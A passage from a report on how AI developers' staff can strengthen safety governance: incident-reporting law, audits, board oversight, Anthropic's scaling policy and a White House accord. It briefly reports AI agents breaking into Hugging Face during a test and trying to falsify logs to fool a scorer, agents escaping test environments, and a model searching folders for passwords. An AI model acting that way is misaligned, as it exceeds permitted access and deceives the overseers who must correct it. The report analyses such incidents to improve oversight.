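|---|---|---|
| Recipient | California's Office of Emergency Services | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| First report | Within 15 days of discovering a critical safety incident | Within 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for other serious harm |
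| Urgent danger | Within 24 hours to a suitable authority if people could soon die or suffer serious injury | No separate deadline |
| Follow-up | No fixed schedule | Updates at least every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolution |

SB 53 defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Theft of model weights, tampering with them or unauthorised access to them counts only if it results in injury or death, and the same condition applies to loss of control of a model. Harm from a catastrophic risk, as the law defines it, also counts. So does a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Large developers must regularly send summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models to the state.

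The Hugging Face break-in did not injure anyone, so only the part about deception could apply. The agents' attempts to falsify their logs look like deception. Another reason to report the break-in is that the test was designed to measure hacking, not deceit. But a company's lawyers could argue that the agents were trying to fool a scorer rather than their developer, or that the event did not materially raise the risk of a catastrophe.

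The European category for cybersecurity breaches fits the case better. Counting from 20 July, when OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in, the five days would have ended on 25 July. But the AI Act's duties apply to models on the EU market, and the main model in this case was an internal prototype. According to *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026), OpenAI had filed at least one serious incident report by September that the act may not have required. The wiki incident doesn't fit the code's categories neatly either, as The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out.

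Reporting to the US federal government is less settled. The Indian Express article *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* reports that in September OpenAI was still working on proposals for how developers could report safety, security and misalignment incidents to the government.

Both sets of rules mostly cover events that have already caused serious harm, so a company that records only what it must report will leave out most of its near misses.

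### What rockets and aircraft teach about failure

In a 2010 study, Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai used records of orbital rocket launches since 1957 to test whether organisations learn more from failure than from success. They estimated how an organisation's past successes and failures affected the chance that its next launch would fail. Failures improved later performance more than successes did, and the knowledge gained from failures faded more slowly. The size of a failure also affected how much organisations learned.

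Launches have clear, visible results, which makes the data unusually good. That visibility also makes the comparison with AI harder, because a rocket explosion forces an investigation, whereas on-call staff can close an alert in a minute. The study is also observational, so organisations that improved after a failure may have received extra money or new managers at the same time.

NASA had a chance to learn from a smaller failure in October 2002, when insulating foam broke off the space shuttle Atlantis during launch and hit one of its boosters. The shuttle returned safely. Managers did not classify the event as an in-flight anomaly, which would have required them to resolve it before the next flight, and they let the deadline for explaining it slip past Columbia's launch in January 2003. Foam struck Columbia's wing during that launch, and the shuttle broke up on its return, killing all seven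 astronauts. The official investigators also found organisational problems similar to those behind the 1986 loss of Challenger.

Aviation has a better system for collecting reports of near misses. In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain on its way into Washington's Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same mountain on the same approach. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for passing the warning to other airlines.

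The US aviation regulator began collecting confidential reports in 1975, but pilots were wary of admitting mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which cannot punish pilots, took over in 1976. Its staff remove identifying details, then warn airlines and the regulator about hazards. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, unless it involved a crime or an accident. NASA has received more than two million reports.

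The system shows that people will report their own mistakes in large numbers when the recipient has no power over their careers. Nobody has run a controlled test of how many accidents it has prevented, and better aircraft, training and navigation also made flying safer. The number of reports doesn't measure how common a hazard is, since pilots choose what to report. AI developers have no shared equivalent, so a near miss at one company can remain unknown to the others, as United's did.

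Stronger evidence supports reviewing events with the people involved. Scott Tannenbaum and Christopher Cerasoli (2013) combined 46 samples from studies of debriefs, in which people discuss what happened and what they would do differently. Debriefs improved performance by about 25% on average compared with control groups. Many of the studies involved training exercises or simulations, so the gain could be smaller after a real incident, when people fear blame.

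Lessons from incidents fade even at companies that take them seriously. Pamela Haunschild and colleagues found in a 2015 study of drug companies that serious errors led firms to focus on safety, but that their attention later drifted back to other goals, such as innovation. People who remember an incident leave, and their replacements see the rule it prompted only as an inconvenience. Each month without an incident also makes the rule look less necessary, even though the rule may be preventing incidents.

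### What staff can change

The engineer from the earlier examples cannot rewrite her company's incident plan, but she may be on call under it. The severity definitions are a good place to start because they are usually in an internal document that a middle manager owns. She could grade last year's events on the invented scale and compare the results with the original grades. If an agent's unauthorised internet access originally received the lowest grade because it did no damage, the manager has a concrete reason to reword the definitions.

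On-call instructions are even easier to change. A version for AI runs could read:

> If a model gets outside its test environment without permission, stop the run before you investigate. You do not need anyone's approval. Then call the safety and security leads. The run stays stopped until someone from a team that does not work on it has read the logs and agreed in writing to restart it. Nobody will count a false alarm against you.

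An executive has to approve the second sentence because it delegates some authority. If the executive refuses, the engineer can ask for the name of a person who will answer within 15 minutes at any hour. OpenAI's alerts on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July all came on a weekend. That may be a coincidence, but agents also run on weekends, so on-call cover should not be thinner then.

Safety and security staff can agree to review their open alerts together for half an hour a week without changing anyone's reporting line. At OpenAI, they would have met at least four times between the late May observation and the alert of 27 June. The security staff might then have recognised the message board when they saw it again. Mixed groups can waste time on events that matter to only one side, so they could limit the agenda to cases where a model did something nobody had asked it to do.

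A drill can show whether the instructions work before a real break-in happens. With permission from the head of security, the engineer starts a harmless test run that triggers a real alert, then records how long it takes for someone to stop it. Suppose it takes 95 minutes, including 70 spent finding someone who knows how to shut down the run. A one-page guide could remove most of that delay.

A bank or hospital that uses someone else's model needs a different drill, because it cannot stop the developer's runs. Its staff can practise switching the AI feature off and doing the work by hand for an hour. They can also ask purchasing to require prompt notice of incidents in the next contract, and check who reads the public security mailbox, since Australia's warning arrived in such a mailbox.

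The last item is a register of overdue fixes. The engineer lists every fix the company promised after an incident, with its owner, due date and severity level. If 12 of 40 fixes are overdue and three of those followed a level 3 event, the engineer also records, for those three, what stays switched off until the fix is done or which executive accepted the risk of continuing. When somebody marks a fix as finished, a second person tries to reproduce the original failure under close supervision. They try again after six months, because someone may have loosened the new setting to make other work easier.

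## Comparing the effect of the four levers

An employee with time for one proposal this quarter could draft a clearer safety page for the board, argue for another tester, ask internal audit to check a release rule, or rewrite the on-call instructions. The choice depends on how much each change would reduce the risk, how soon it would take effect, what it would cost, and whether it would survive a bad quarter or a new chief executive. Timing matters because a company that needs nine months to set up a board committee may have released two more models by then.

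People with limited authority also have to consider how far they can move each lever. An engineer who cannot give the board a veto can still get the severity scale improved this month, although a veto could prevent more harm.

The table compares the levers on all five points. "Experiment" means researchers compared people or organisations that got a change with a control group. "Correlation" means they compared organisations that already differed. A "case" is one organisation's experience, and a "judgement" rests on reasoning alone.

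| | Board oversight | Budget allocation | Audit scope | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the risk reduction | Banks with stronger risk officers had lower tail risk (correlation) | Unknown, though deep cuts preceded the Texas City explosion (case) | Independent checks reduced factory pollution and workplace injuries (experiment) | Debriefs improved performance by about 25% (experiment) |
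| Speed | Weeks to months, unless a trigger forces an urgent meeting (judgement) | Up to a year in the normal round, though Anthropic moved staff mid-year (case) | Six to eight weeks for a focused review, up to a year for a planned audit (judgement) | Hours, as when OpenAI's responders began stopping tests in July (case) |
| Cost | A few pages and some of the directors' time, plus any delay they order (judgement) | High, since Anthropic's effort took about 150 product engineers (case) | Weeks of work for auditors and safety staff (judgement) | On-call cover and interrupted runs (judgement) |
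| Durability | High if an outside agreement protects it, as at OpenAI (case) | Low without a ring-fence, as OpenAI's 20% promise suggests (case) | Moderate, because auditors can repeat a check every year (judgement) | Fades as attention drifts, as it did at drug companies (correlation) |
| Reach of staff with limited authority | Low: they can draft papers and propose triggers (judgement) | Low to moderate: they can supply figures and ask for a trial (judgement) | Moderate: they can suggest an audit and point to the records (judgement) | High: they can often rewrite instructions and run drills (judgement) |

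Audits have the best evidence of the four levers, but they may not have the largest effect. Researchers could run good studies of independent checks because they can count injuries and measure smoke, but they could not randomly assign boards to AI developers. None of the experiments took place at an AI company, and their results are in different units, so nobody can rank the effects by size.

### Find, escalate, act

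A simple model is more useful for choosing a lever than the table. A company corrects a problem only if somebody finds it, somebody passes it to a person with authority, and that person acts:

chance of correction = chance of finding × chance of escalating × chance of acting

Suppose a company finds 80% of its safety problems, staff escalate 30% of the problems found, and managers act on half of the problems escalated. The company then corrects 12 of every 100 problems (0.8 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.12). These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured them at an AI developer.

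If the company buys better monitoring and raises detection to 0.95, the result rises only to about 0.14. If it doubles escalation to 0.6, the result doubles to 0.24. Even perfect detection would raise the result only to 0.15, because the people who found the extra problems would not escalate most of them. Perfect action would raise it to 0.24 and perfect escalation to 0.40.

Another company might find only 20% of its problems but escalate 80% of those and fix 80% of the ones it escalates. It would fix about 13 in 100, almost the same as the first company, but it needs monitoring, which would be nearly useless to the first. The best lever therefore depends on which step is weakest. Audits and testing budgets mostly help a company find problems. Incident routines and board triggers help with escalation. Fixing problems depends on directors and executives, and on whether anyone has time to do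 the work.

Staff can make a rough estimate from their own records. Suppose last year's files contain 20 known safety problems, of which six reached someone who could fix them and three got fixed. The escalation rate was then 30% and the action rate 50%. The records don't include problems nobody found, but a drill can help estimate detection. If the safety team plants ten harmless faults and colleagues notice eight, the detection rate is around 80%. All three estimates are imprecise. With six cases out of 20, the true chance of escalation could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 54%. Staff can use such estimates to spot a step that almost always fails, but not to choose between two mediocre ones.

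### How one lever can help or spoil another

Changing one of the three chances often changes the others. Better monitoring software may produce so many alerts that staff escalate a smaller share of them. If detection rises to 0.95 but escalation falls from 0.3 to 0.25, the company corrects 0.119 of its problems, slightly fewer than before it bought the software. More action, however, may increase escalation, because employees who see managers fix reported problems may be more willing to speak up. If action rises to 0.7 and escalation rises to 0.4 as a result, the company corrects 0.22 of its problems.

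Auditors depend on the board to act on their findings. If the directors accept a finding and never ask whether the problem was fixed, the audit has only documented it. The board also depends on the auditors, because without them it may have only management's word that the problem was fixed.

A stop rule needs spare days in the release schedule. Without them, every stop delays the launch, and whoever is on call will soon learn that stops are unpopular. If the schedule has three spare days, a two-day stop doesn't delay the launch. An engineer who wants a stop rule may therefore need to talk to the release manager about adding spare days before she discusses the rule's wording with security.

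Adding a second channel for concerns can help more than improving the first. If staff have two independent channels and each passes on 30% of problems, the chance that at least one passes on a given problem is 1 − 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.51, and the company corrects about 20% of its problems. The gain disappears if both channels end with the same executive.

*Who Can Say No?* (2026) applies a similar idea to the whole industry. It argues that no single organisation controls frontier AI, because the models, computing power, applications and deployment belong to different parties in different countries. It proposes several partly independent centres that each have their own lever and watch one another. Departments of one company are much less independent because they share a chief executive, but the same reasoning supports having internal audit report directly to the board.

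### What experts recommend

Because so little measurement exists, people often turn to expert opinion. Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, put 50 statements about what AI developers should do to experts from developers, universities and civil society. They invited 92 people and 51 replied, rating each statement from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). On average, 85% of the respondents agreed with a given statement. These eight bear most directly on the four levers:

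| Lever | What developers should have or do | Agreed | Mean rating | Respondents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board oversight | A permanent board risk committee | 81% | 1.39 | 37 |
| Board oversight | A chief risk officer | 79% | 1.38 | 38 |
| Budget allocation | A significant fraction of staff on safety rather than capabilities | 96% | 1.69 | 51 |
| Audit scope | An internal audit team that reports to the board | 86% | 1.29 | 51 |
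| Audit scope | Outside audits of governance | 86% | 1.34 | 37 |
| Audit scope | Outside audits of models before deployment | 98% | 1.80 | 51 |
| Incident response | Reports of accidents and near misses to governments and other developers | 96% | 1.72 | 51 |
| Incident response | An emergency plan that the company practises | 96% | 1.65 | 51 |

Support for internal audit and the board committee is effectively tied. Internal audit had 86% support and the committee 81%, but four of the 37 people who rated the committee chose "I don't know". Among those with an opinion, 91% favoured the committee, which puts it ahead of internal audit.

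The experts supported specific activities, such as testing models and reporting incidents, more strongly than structures such as committees and audit teams. Unfamiliarity may explain part of the gap, since a quarter of the experts answered "I don't know" about enterprise risk management, a company-wide system for handling risk. Respondents from AI developers rated the board committee higher than internal audit (1.61 against 1.12), while academics rated internal audit higher. But the groups were small, and no difference between them on any single practice was statistically significant.

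Schuett and colleagues suspect that their abstract wording made it easier to agree. Someone who wants 10% of staff to work on safety and someone who wants 50% could both endorse "a significant fraction". They also chose whom to invite, probably favouring people they knew, and did not ask respondents for their reasons.

Risto Uuk and colleagues (2024) surveyed 76 experts in fields such as AI safety, critical infrastructure, democratic processes, weapons of mass destruction, and discrimination. The experts judged the effectiveness and technical feasibility of 27 measures against large-scale risks from AI, and considered many of them effective. Three stood out: reporting safety incidents and sharing security information, outside audits of models before deployment, and risk assessments before deployment. Each had more than 60% agreement in all four risk areas, and more than 40% of respondents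 included each in their preferred combination.

Those results favour incident response and audits. Pre-deployment assessments need a budget for testers' time. However, the results describe experts' expectations, which nobody checked against companies that had adopted the measures.

Newer surveys cover other questions. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) ran a Delphi study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, in which experts answered anonymously, read each other's reasons and could then revise their answers. The 272 participants rated 24 risks in late 2025. They gave 18 of the risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if organisations and governments carried on as usual. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses. With "pragmatic mitigations", only five risks remained above 10%. The experts evidently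 believe that precautions help, but they judged them as a package, so we cannot use their answers to rank a board committee against an audit. *Expert Survey* (2025) covers priorities for technical research, among which evaluation, monitoring and forecasting ranked highest.

Agreement among experts that a practice is worthwhile does not measure its effect. Most people would agree that a house should have both smoke alarms and fire doors, but that doesn't show which saves more lives. Experts who read the same papers can also share the same mistake. Nor does agreement guarantee that companies will adopt a practice. Most of the experts wanted internal audit in 2023, yet more than half of the policies that Stelling and colleagues scored two years later received no points for it. Another survey would not solve the problem of poor implementation despite apparent consensus, which *Open Problems in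 Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) treats separately from a lack of scientific or technical consensus.

### Does one lever decide everything?

A strong board does little if problems never reach it. OpenAI's directors, for example, could have overruled the on-call staff's advice in June only if somebody had told them about it. Some people think comparing the levers is pointless because only the board has real power, and at some companies they may be right. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that developers' safety frameworks sometimes lack clear decision authority. Suppose staff at such a company find 90% of problems and escalate 90% of those, but executives act on only 10% of what is escalated. The company corrects about 8% of its problems, and a board that raised action to 50% would bring that to about 41%.

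Another view, supported by a good deal of evidence, is that money decides everything. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if they approach dangerous limits, and that some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. The experts in the Delphi study rated competition between developers as severe a risk as dangerous capabilities.

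Yet OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, and Anthropic stopped work on most new features to strengthen its security. If these decisions count as being about money because they may have protected future revenue, then every decision could, and the claim no longer helps anyone predict which proposals will succeed. It is more useful to say that a safeguard is less likely to survive if it is expensive and competitors do without it. Some safeguards are cheap, such as a line for dissent in a board paper.

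A company controls the people who do its internal checks. This is a real weakness, and the case for outside audit as the only credible check rests on it. Brundage and colleagues therefore want outside auditors to have deep access to information that companies keep private. But outside auditors are not necessarily independent, since the auditors who falsely cleared Gujarat's factories were outsiders too.

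An audit can also be effective without convincing outsiders. An internal auditor, for example, may find the engineer's four unfinished tests and get the release rule enforced. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) suggests that reviewers can agree to keep their findings confidential, which may make companies more open with them. Such a review could uncover more, but if the company announced only that the review had taken place, the public would have less reason to believe it. Outside audits are probably the best way to convince outsiders, but a company that mainly wants to find its own faults needs both internal and outside audits.

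Finally, companies may make real changes only in response to incidents. Insurance Business' *Widening ‘AI proof gap’ exposes weak governance behind board-level enthusiasm* quotes an adviser, Puthiyamadam, who has repeatedly seen that with new technology "guardrails come after an incident occurs - not before". OpenAI, for example, extended its monitoring after the Hugging Face break-in.

Other changes don't fit the pattern of reform following an incident. California passed SB 53 in 2025, and Anthropic began moving engineers to security three months before it disclosed its own break-ins. Companies also tend to announce reforms after an incident, when people are asking, so outsiders may hear less about reforms made at other times. Incidents often change nothing, as with the foam that hit the shuttle Atlantis. An incident makes managers willing to listen for a few weeks, and someone who has already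 written a costed one-page proposal can use that time, since one started after the incident may be finished too late.

### Where to start in each role

An employee who knows which step is weakest should start there, even if another lever is easier to reach. If they don't know, the best place to start is usually the part of the process they already work on, because they have the records and need fewer people's permission.

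| Role | Lever within reach | First move |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher | Board oversight, through the results that directors eventually read | Before a test starts, write down which score should send the result to the board |
| Security engineer | Incident response | Look up how long the last ten serious alerts took to reach someone who could stop the run |
| Risk or compliance analyst | Incident response and the board's safety page | Compare the company's incident log with what outsiders have reported |
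| Finance manager | Budget allocation | Ask for testing hours and spare days in every launch request |
| Internal auditor | Audit scope | Pick three repairs that someone has marked as finished and ask for the evidence |

The researcher should set the threshold in advance because a worrying result is easier to explain away if people choose the threshold after seeing it. If the team has already agreed to tell the board about any model that breaks into more than five of 30 test systems, a sixth break-in is enough reason to do so, and nobody has to accuse a colleague of hiding it.

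The compliance analyst can point to existing duties. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), signatories of the EU code must look for serious incidents in media reports, research papers and incident databases, and give customers and other outsiders a clear way to report them. The analyst could spend two hours a month checking those sources. If outsiders reported a case that is missing from the company's log, it is also rare evidence about the first step in the model, the problems that nobody inside the company found.

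At a bank or retailer that buys its AI, the finance manager may have more influence than the researcher, because the manager has to approve the purchase. The manager can withhold approval until the business case includes the cost of checking the system's output and of doing the work by hand when staff switch it off. The wish to avoid embarrassment may also help. In the survey behind the Insurance Business article, 78% of nearly 1,000 senior US business leaders lacked full confidence that their organisation could pass an independent audit of its AI governance within 90 days. The survey comes from a consultancy, and consultancies profit from such worries. Still, an internal auditor at one of these firms could offer a practice audit of ten AI systems, checking who approved each one and when somebody last tested its off switch.

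## Changing existing structures step by step

An internal auditor can learn from a practice audit of ten AI systems, but the way the company works changes when a written procedure requires the same check for every new system. Staff with limited authority mostly achieve reforms of about this size, so they need to know whether small reforms add up and what makes them last.

### How small changes add up

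The political scientist Charles Lindblom defended small steps in "The Science of 'Muddling Through'" (1959). He argued that nobody can rank every goal and compare every possible policy for a complicated problem, as officials do in textbooks. In practice, officials compare a few options that differ slightly from the current policy, try one, and correct it when it goes wrong. Because each step resembles the last, they can predict its effects fairly well, and a mistake does little harm.

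People can also agree on a step without sharing a goal. One executive may fear a catastrophe and another a lawsuit, yet both can support a rule that tests must finish before a release. Lindblom conceded that officials who proceed by small steps can miss an excellent policy because no series of such steps leads to it.

James Mahoney and Kathleen Thelen classified such changes in "A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change" (2010). Three of their forms are common in AI governance:

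| Form | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Layering | People add a new rule alongside the old ones | In April 2026 Anthropic let its Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews of risk reports, while executives kept the power to approve the reports |
| Conversion | People turn an existing body or power to a new purpose | Two state attorneys general used their supervision of charities to secure powers for OpenAI's safety committee |
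| Drift | A rule stays the same but loses force because conditions change | A rule that requires tests before public release covers less of the danger once staff and AI agents use models internally for weeks beforehand |

Their fourth form, displacement, means replacing the old rules outright. The likely form depends on whether a rule's defenders can block its repeal and how much room the rule leaves for interpretation. An employee who cannot get a rule repealed can often add another alongside it. If a rule is loosely worded and nobody guards it closely, she may be able to apply it to AI without changing its wording.

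Drift is the easiest form of change to overlook because nobody has to decide anything. The theory comes mostly from the study of governments and doesn't predict which changes will make a company safer.

### Why small reforms fail

John Meyer and Brian Rowan explained in 1977 why organisations adopt rules that they don't follow. A company wants investors, regulators and recruits to consider it responsible, so it sets up the structures they expect. Those structures can get in the way of daily work, so the company may decouple the two. For example, a risk committee meets every month, but the release manager keeps to the same dates as before. Managers also avoid looking closely at whether the structures affect the work, because they would then have to choose between them.

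James Westphal and Edward Zajac (2001) studied decoupling at large US companies that had announced plans to buy back their own shares. Some never carried out the plans, and this was more likely where top executives had more power over the board. The finding is a correlation, and share buybacks have little to do with AI, but it gives staff a reason to be suspicious of reforms at companies whose directors rarely overrule the chief executive.

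Other reforms stop working when the company reorganises. If a procedure assigns a check to the catastrophic risk team and the company then splits up that team, as OpenAI did, nobody has to do the check until someone rewrites the procedure. It is safer to assign the check to a role the company always has to fill, such as release manager.

A reform can also lose its sponsor, as OpenAI's superalignment team did when Ilya Sutskever stopped coming to work. Elections can remove sponsors too. In 2023 the Biden administration obtained voluntary safety commitments from leading AI companies. After Donald Trump won the 2024 election, FedScoop's *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here* asked 16 signatories whether they would keep their commitments. Only some explicitly said yes, and Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment. Declining to comment doesn't necessarily mean a company has dropped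 its commitments, and FedScoop could not tell whether the commitments had caused the companies' safety work.

Competition can also weaken a rule. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a useful example because the company published the old rules, the new rules, and its reasons for the change.

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.0

The original 2023 policy used if-then commitments. For example, if a model became able to help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic had to have stricter safeguards in place. The company also implied that it would pause development if it could not provide them. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that implied promise.

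Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The second group includes security strong enough to resist most state-backed thieves. The company kept its existing safeguards and added a public roadmap of nonbinding safety goals, along with a risk report every three to six months explaining why it considers continuing justified.

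Anthropic's main reason was competition. It argues that if one developer stops while others continue, the least careful companies set the pace and the careful one loses its chance to do safety research. Its tests had also become hard to interpret. Anthropic says its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low, but those tests don't show that the risk is high. It adds that the safeguards it had in mind for later models might be impossible for one company to achieve alone.

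Williams and Freund give a further reason in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare it.

Critics reply that a promise is of little use if the company can drop it when it becomes hard to keep. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz writes that the change broke promises many people had relied on for important decisions, and that the new policy is built around flexibility. Williams and Freund worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that other developers will weaken their own policies without adding the new reports. They also object that Anthropic sets its own goals, grades its own progress and decides what to redact.

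Williams and Freund still came to view the update more favourably, because they would rather a company be honest about its limits than make promises it won't keep. They also note that an escape clause in the old policy let Anthropic lower its safeguards if competitors did not match them, so the old promise was weaker than many people believed.

The new default may matter more than the lost promise. Under the old policy, Anthropic started from strong future safeguards and had to justify lowering them. It now starts from weaker ones and raises them if other companies do the same or if it has a clear lead. The policy requires a delay in two situations, which probably won't apply most of the time. Both involve models that could dramatically speed up AI research. In the first, Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. In the second, it has strong evidence that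 all competitors with such models have contained the risk, and its own safeguards are weaker than theirs.

Competition also doesn't explain why the policy omits some less demanding commitments. Williams and Freund suggest a minimum number of staff for the roadmap's goals, or board approval before releasing models above a certain capability. Neither would have required Anthropic to stop while its competitors continued.

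### What happened after version 3.0

The rewrite strengthened some controls. Staff who suspect a breach can now report it to an executive other than the officer who approves releases, and a board member receives any report about that officer's conduct. Two months later, Anthropic gave the trust the power to request outside reviews and the right to approve the reviewers.

Another change, however, reduced staff access to risk reports. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* promised unredacted reports to all staff with regular clearance. Since July, the policy has promised them to at least 200 employees, and other staff with regular clearance get a lightly redacted version. The company cites its growth and the sensitivity of some information, which is reasonable, but fewer people can now notice that a public report left out something important.

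The roadmap has produced at least one result. Anthropic aimed to build an internal method for bypassing its own safeguards against biological and chemical weapons that would match everything found by outside participants in its bug bounty. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that, by the company's own assessment, it met this goal in October, almost three months early.

Anthropic's policy did not obviously require the six-week training delay that the company announced in November. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company also moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work. Eadicicco (2026) adds in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that it paused the general release of new advanced models. A company can evidently pause without having promised to, but its leaders can then end the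 pause whenever they like, and employees who think it ended too early have no rule to point to.

Dario Amodei also used the announcement to call for laws that would let regulators block the training or release of a dangerous model. This partly answers Williams and Freund, who had argued that a company so worried about competition should push harder for regulation. Other critics doubt how far Anthropic will go in supporting regulation. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz describes a leaked draft bill from the company that would have overridden much state law. Amodei defended Anthropic's record by citing costly decisions, such as delaying its Mythos model and supporting California's SB 53.

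### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence applies to several competitors at once, which could make its safeguards easier to keep. President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026. It describes four layers of controls and audits. CNA (2026), a Singaporean broadcaster, cited a White House statement in reporting that officials met the companies on 3 December and announced dates.

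| Layer | What the accord asks for | Date | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitoring of models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including whether they hack or enter systems in unintended ways | Process announced by 31 December 2026; minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027 | What counts as the minimum |
| Internal team | Staff who check that the controls work and that someone fixes the problems | 31 December 2026 | What the team can see and whom it reports to |
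| External auditor | Independent assessment of the controls | Hired by 31 December 2026 | The auditor's qualifications, scope and methods, and whether anyone publishes the findings |
| Board committee | Independent directors who receive the reports and ensure that problems get fixed | Companies "will aim" to hold a first review by 31 January 2027 | What the committee must do about a serious finding |

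The accord is voluntary. According to the National Law Review, it creates no penalties and assigns no federal agency to check compliance. Its text says it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, which may raise antitrust concerns, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development.

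The December statement is the newest public information about the timetable. A company that hires its auditor on 31 December has 31 days until the committee's target date, but a focused audit takes six to eight weeks, so most committees will probably discuss plans rather than findings at their first meeting. The auditor may also start work before the company has finished writing the standards it will test.

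A company could meet every deadline without changing much by renaming its safety team, extending a contract with an evaluator it already uses, and adding one item to an existing committee's agenda. Meyer and Rowan would expect many companies to do this.

### Using the deadline to settle the details

Lawyers and company secretaries who have never worked on a model release often draft the committee's charter, the auditor's contract and the internal team's mandate. Three usable sentences from an employee in mid-December may influence these documents more than a ten-page critique in February.

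The charter should state what happens after bad news, since the accord leaves this open. A draft could read:

> At least four times a year, the committee meets the external auditor without executives present. Management answers every finding in writing within 30 days. If a serious finding is still open when the company wants to release a model, the committee decides whether to allow the release.

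If executives strike out the last sentence, the employee can suggest that the committee just be notified of the open finding before the release. This gives directors less power, but they could no longer say they didn't know about the finding.

The accord covers training as well as deployment, so an employee can argue that an audit limited to public products would leave out the company's commitments on training. The audit contract should therefore cover internal research models and tests run by outside partners. It should also require the auditor to list everything they asked for and did not get.

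The internal team needs permanent access to run logs, test results and incident records. If it has to ask the audited team for each file, the audited team controls what it sees. The internal team should report to the committee or to the head of internal audit, and the executive who approves releases should not set its members' pay. If the company insists that the team report to that executive, an employee can still ask for a written right to contact the committee's chair directly.

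Employees of a bank or hospital that buys AI can use the dates too. In January, the purchasing department can ask each supplier that signed the accord who its auditor is and whether the audit covers the model the buyer uses. If a supplier refuses to answer, the buyer can consider that when the contract comes up for renewal.

### Twelve months for one middle manager

Most reforms don't have a White House deadline. Suppose a middle manager runs the team that maintains an AI developer's testing software. Company policy requires safety tests before a public release, but staff and AI agents often start using new models weeks before the release. The policy was adequate when internal use meant a few researchers trying out a chatbot, so this is a case of drift. The company, the manager and the figures are invented.

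| Months | Step | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Document the gap | Last year, 5 of 8 models went into wide internal use before any safety tests had finished |
| 3–5 | Run a trial | Two new models go through six short tests first, which delays each by two working days |
| 6–7 | Attach the check to an existing process | The system that grants access to unreleased models now requires the test results |
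| 8–9 | Get it audited | Auditors find that 4 of 5 models since the start of the trial followed the rule |
| 10 | Report to the board | Directors see the figures before and after, and the one failure |
| 11–12 | Protect it from quiet repeal | Removing the check requires a written reason |

She starts with dates that anyone can check, namely when each model became available to more than 100 people and when its first tests finished. She doesn't yet claim that the early use caused harm, because she has no evidence that it did. She shows the dates to the head of research, whose teams would have to wait for the tests, and asks for a trial on two models.

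During the trial, one model searches shared folders for passwords, and the security team restricts its access before the wider launch. One finding from two models is too little to estimate how often the tests will find a problem, but it shows skeptical colleagues that two days of testing can find one.

The step in months 6 and 7 does the most to make the check last. The IT department adds one required field to the system managers already use to approve access to unreleased models. The field must contain either the test results or the name of an executive who accepts the risk of going ahead without them. If the manager leaves or the company reorganises her team, the field stays unless someone takes the trouble to remove it.

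She asks for the audit in month 4, two months before the board approves the auditors' plan. The auditors discover that one research group registered its model under an old model's name and so avoided the tests. This is embarrassing for her but useful, since her own figures had shown five out of five. IT closes the loophole, and the auditors try to use it themselves before they mark it as fixed.

In her page for the board in month 10, she reports that the share of models tested before wide internal use rose from 3 of 8 to 4 of 5. She also describes the loophole and gives the delay, which would have totaled ten working days if each of the five models had waited two days. The directors can't conclude from five models that the company is safer, but they can see that people mostly follow the rule and decide whether to extend it.

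Her last request is a clause in the procedure:

> Anyone who wants to remove or weaken this check must give the reason in writing and name the executive who accepts the risk. The board's safety committee must receive both before the change takes effect.

The clause puts the burden of justification on whoever wants to weaken her small rule, as the old default once did for Anthropic's policy. It can't stop a determined executive. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy went ahead even though the board had to approve it and the company had to publish the new text and record the differences. But outsiders could read the reasons and dispute them. If an executive writes that "no competitor does these tests", for example, an auditor can check a year later whether that was true.

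If the head of research refuses the trial, the manager can still take her dates to the auditors straight away. If the trial costs more than expected, she can drop the slowest tests and record why. She should also make sure that a colleague knows how to run the check, so that it can continue if she leaves.

### When small steps are not enough

In a 1964 reply to Lindblom, Yehezkel Dror argued that small steps suit an organisation only if its present results are broadly satisfactory and its problems and means of dealing with them stay much the same. A frontier developer might not meet any of these conditions.

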